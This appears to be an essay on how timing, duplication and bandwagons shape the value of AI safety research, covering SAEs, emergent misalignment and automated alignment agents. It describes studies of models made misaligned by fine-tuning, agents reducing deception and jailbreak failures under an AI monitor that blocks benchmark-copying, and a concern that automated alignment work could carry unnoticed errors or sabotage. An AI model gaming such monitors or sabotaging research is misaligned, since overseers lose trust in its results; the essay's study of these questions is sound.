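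In the model, every person-year is also equally useful, although the first people on a topic get the easiest problems. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that starting early lets a person do a larger share of the total work. Another replied that anyone who takes the easy problems leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out.

The second commenter made an exception for fields that grow in response to earlier work, but doubted that AI safety was one. The exception seems to apply to a single agenda, because follow-up papers respond to earlier ones. People who join an agenda early can also contribute to this growth. Turner and colleagues made datasets that later researchers used, and this could easily be worth more than the time spent making them.

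### Work the crowd avoids

Thirty people working for a month can be less useful than one person working for 30 months. Ord used the term "serial depth" for problems with a long series of stages, each of which must be finished before the next can begin. If a line of research has five stages of six months each, it takes two and a half years however many people join. Someone who gets through half of the first stage before others join can bring the finish three months closer, which the figure of half a person-year doesn't capture. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, and the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

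John Wentworth, who also wrote the case against control research, thinks the field systematically neglects its hardest problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two graduates who enter the field through a programme like MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. He produces small but tangible results, carries on, and keeps getting funded.

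A field can fill up with easy problems even if everyone means well and nobody makes an obvious mistake, because people can easily see progress but not its effect on humanity's survival. Wentworth adds that many newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to approach it, and switch to something easier without quite noticing.

The record partly supports Wentworth, since ease of entry best explains which agendas filled quickly. He mostly assumes in his post that the easy work was less valuable, and the record doesn't show that. One later reviewer of the post thought much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another reviewer found his description of newcomers insightful, but thought people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity.

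Joining a topic early adds the most value when few others will follow. Two people who spend three years on a neglected topic add six person-years of work that nobody else would have done. When Prometheus, a forum user, admitted to seeing newcomers to AI safety as competition, a commenter replied that the field as a whole was getting more crowded, but many very important topics still had fewer than five people seriously working on them. The commenter worked in policy and was guessing about technical research.

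Alice's problem was also neglected, and her months of work on it produced nothing anyone else could use. Someone who chooses a neglected topic accepts a much higher chance of total failure in return for doing work others won't do.

### Duplicated work and bandwagons

When many researchers take up an agenda at once, they will duplicate some of each other's work. In June 2025, three groups published papers that involved fine-tuning language models on harmful medical advice. If a third of the work is duplication, the 15 person-years in the model amount to only ten person-years of distinct work.

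Some duplication is useful, though. The three groups used different models and their own test settings, and their agreement is much of the reason to believe that emergent misalignment isn't a quirk of one dataset. The blogger lost most of a research plan to two new papers before running the first experiment, which is a clearer example of waste, but a small one.

No one seems to have measured duplication in AI safety, but economists have studied races to publish in structural biology. In Hill and Stein's model, from *Race to the Bottom*, scientists decide how long to let a project mature. Each extra month improves the work but gives a rival more time to publish first. The most promising projects draw the most competitors, so the model predicts that they will be the most rushed and the lowest in quality.

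According to Kellogg Insight (2025), scientists in the most competitive races released their protein structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and their work was significantly worse. Scientists also seem to fear losing more than they should. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that scientists expected a beaten team to get 59% fewer citations, but the actual penalty was 21%.

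These findings probably overstate the problem for an agenda like emergent misalignment. Two teams studying why a model becomes misaligned can find different parts of the answer, unlike two teams trying to solve the same protein structure. Still, researchers who saw six follow-ups appear in one month had good reason to hurry.

Many researchers can also rush into a weak research direction, and SAEs are the obvious candidate. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) wrote that he had "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon" after reading about a method for tracing circuits with SAE features. He built a visualisation tool at a hackathon, then worked on extending the method in Neel Nanda's MATS training phase. He mainly concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also looked for the circuits behind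 refusals in a small Gemma model and found little of interest.

Tan left for Owain Evans's MATS stream in January 2025, and the next month he was second author of the founding paper on emergent misalignment. His case is limited evidence, because he had spent only about six months on the work he left, and he blamed his own lack of motivation and mentorship as well as the method. But he left while optimism about interpretability was still rising, and the team he joined found something new.

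Other people in the field have worried about conformity in general. FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of interviews with experts, lists "not enough independent thought" among the most common answers to a question about the AI safety movement's mistakes. There was no consensus, and other interviewees complained about too much theory or insularity.

The best reply on SAEs is agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. agarriga attributes much of the boom to Nanda's charisma and the number of keen young people he was mentoring, which comes close to describing a bandwagon. But agarriga also thinks the retreat is an overcorrection, and that SAEs are still the best attempt so far at separating the concepts a language model uses. This view is more credible because SAEs had not helped in agarriga's own research. If it is right,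 researchers may have both taken up SAEs and moved away from them too quickly.

Fast follow-up helps even when a research lead is weak, because a large group discovers the weakness sooner. Google DeepMind's team changed course 17 months after Anthropic's first SAE paper, by which time researchers at several organisations had tried the method on real tasks. Three people working alone might have needed years to collect that evidence. The effort wasted on a weak lead therefore depends on how long people keep working on it after the evidence turns against it.

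### Automated researchers as followers

AI systems could shorten the lag further. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces known safety failures in language models with little human involvement. In April, Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that its agents outperformed human researchers on weak-to-strong generalisation, an agenda that seemed to have lost people by 2025.

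A larger study came out in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce, one at a time. The list included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations. For each failure the process was as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing literature.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
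3. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.
5. The agents posted their results on a shared forum and started again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the method closed, (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that made no progress on even one benchmark would score zero.

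Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the search took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

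The humans were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Anthropic's most striking figures, 85% of the gap for the agents on deception and 20% for people, compare the agents' best results with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which made the target easy to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

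At about $4 an hour each, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960 in model time, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

None of this measures the lag between a finding and its follow-ups, because the failures were well known and already had benchmarks, whereas the first follow-ups on emergent misalignment had to start from a new result. To test whether AI shortens that lag, researchers could give agents a finding on the day it is published and record when they produce follow-up work. Still, the founding paper on emergent misalignment came with training data and test questions, so some of its follow-ups look like work that such agents could have attempted within days.

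### What is left for people to do early

The agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each condition was a single run. Two extra agents could run only methods that an AI judge considered novel. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, so it isn't clear how much relying on published methods hurt the results.

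Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. If a failure already has good benchmarks, joining early or bringing a clever method early seems to be of little value, because the agents can find something comparable within hours.

People had still chosen the ten failures and decided how to measure them, and this choice had a large effect. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones. They also warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. In January 2025, before anyone had described emergent misalignment, these agents would have had no benchmark for it. The study didn't test whether Claude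 could have found the problem itself, so it gives no reason to think that finding new problems will remain a job for people.

Early human work may count for less if AI systems will soon do most of the research. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a forum post, makes this argument about alignment research, and one commenter replied that he already discounts such work for that reason. In an older thread, *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, a contributor expected that any effective method would probably have been developed later anyway, and that its main use was to speed up the methods after it.

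The size of the discount depends on how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes an additive view, in which people do some of the necessary research, AI does more, and only the total matters. If AI systems will supply the equivalent of 10,000 person-years, an extra person-year now hardly changes that total. Under a multiplicative view, an early insight that made all of that later work 1% more productive would be worth 100 person-years. The multiplicative view fits founding papers better than routine follow-ups.

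Somebody also has to direct the AI researchers toward an agenda. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* thought people outside the big companies could do this with publicly available models, and should learn now how to use AI researchers well. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that the companies have more computing power.

Being early keeps more of its value when research is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Google DeepMind could test SAEs against a linear probe and found that they did worse, but there may be no such test for a claim about systems that don't exist yet, and many agents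 building on a mistake would make it look well supported.
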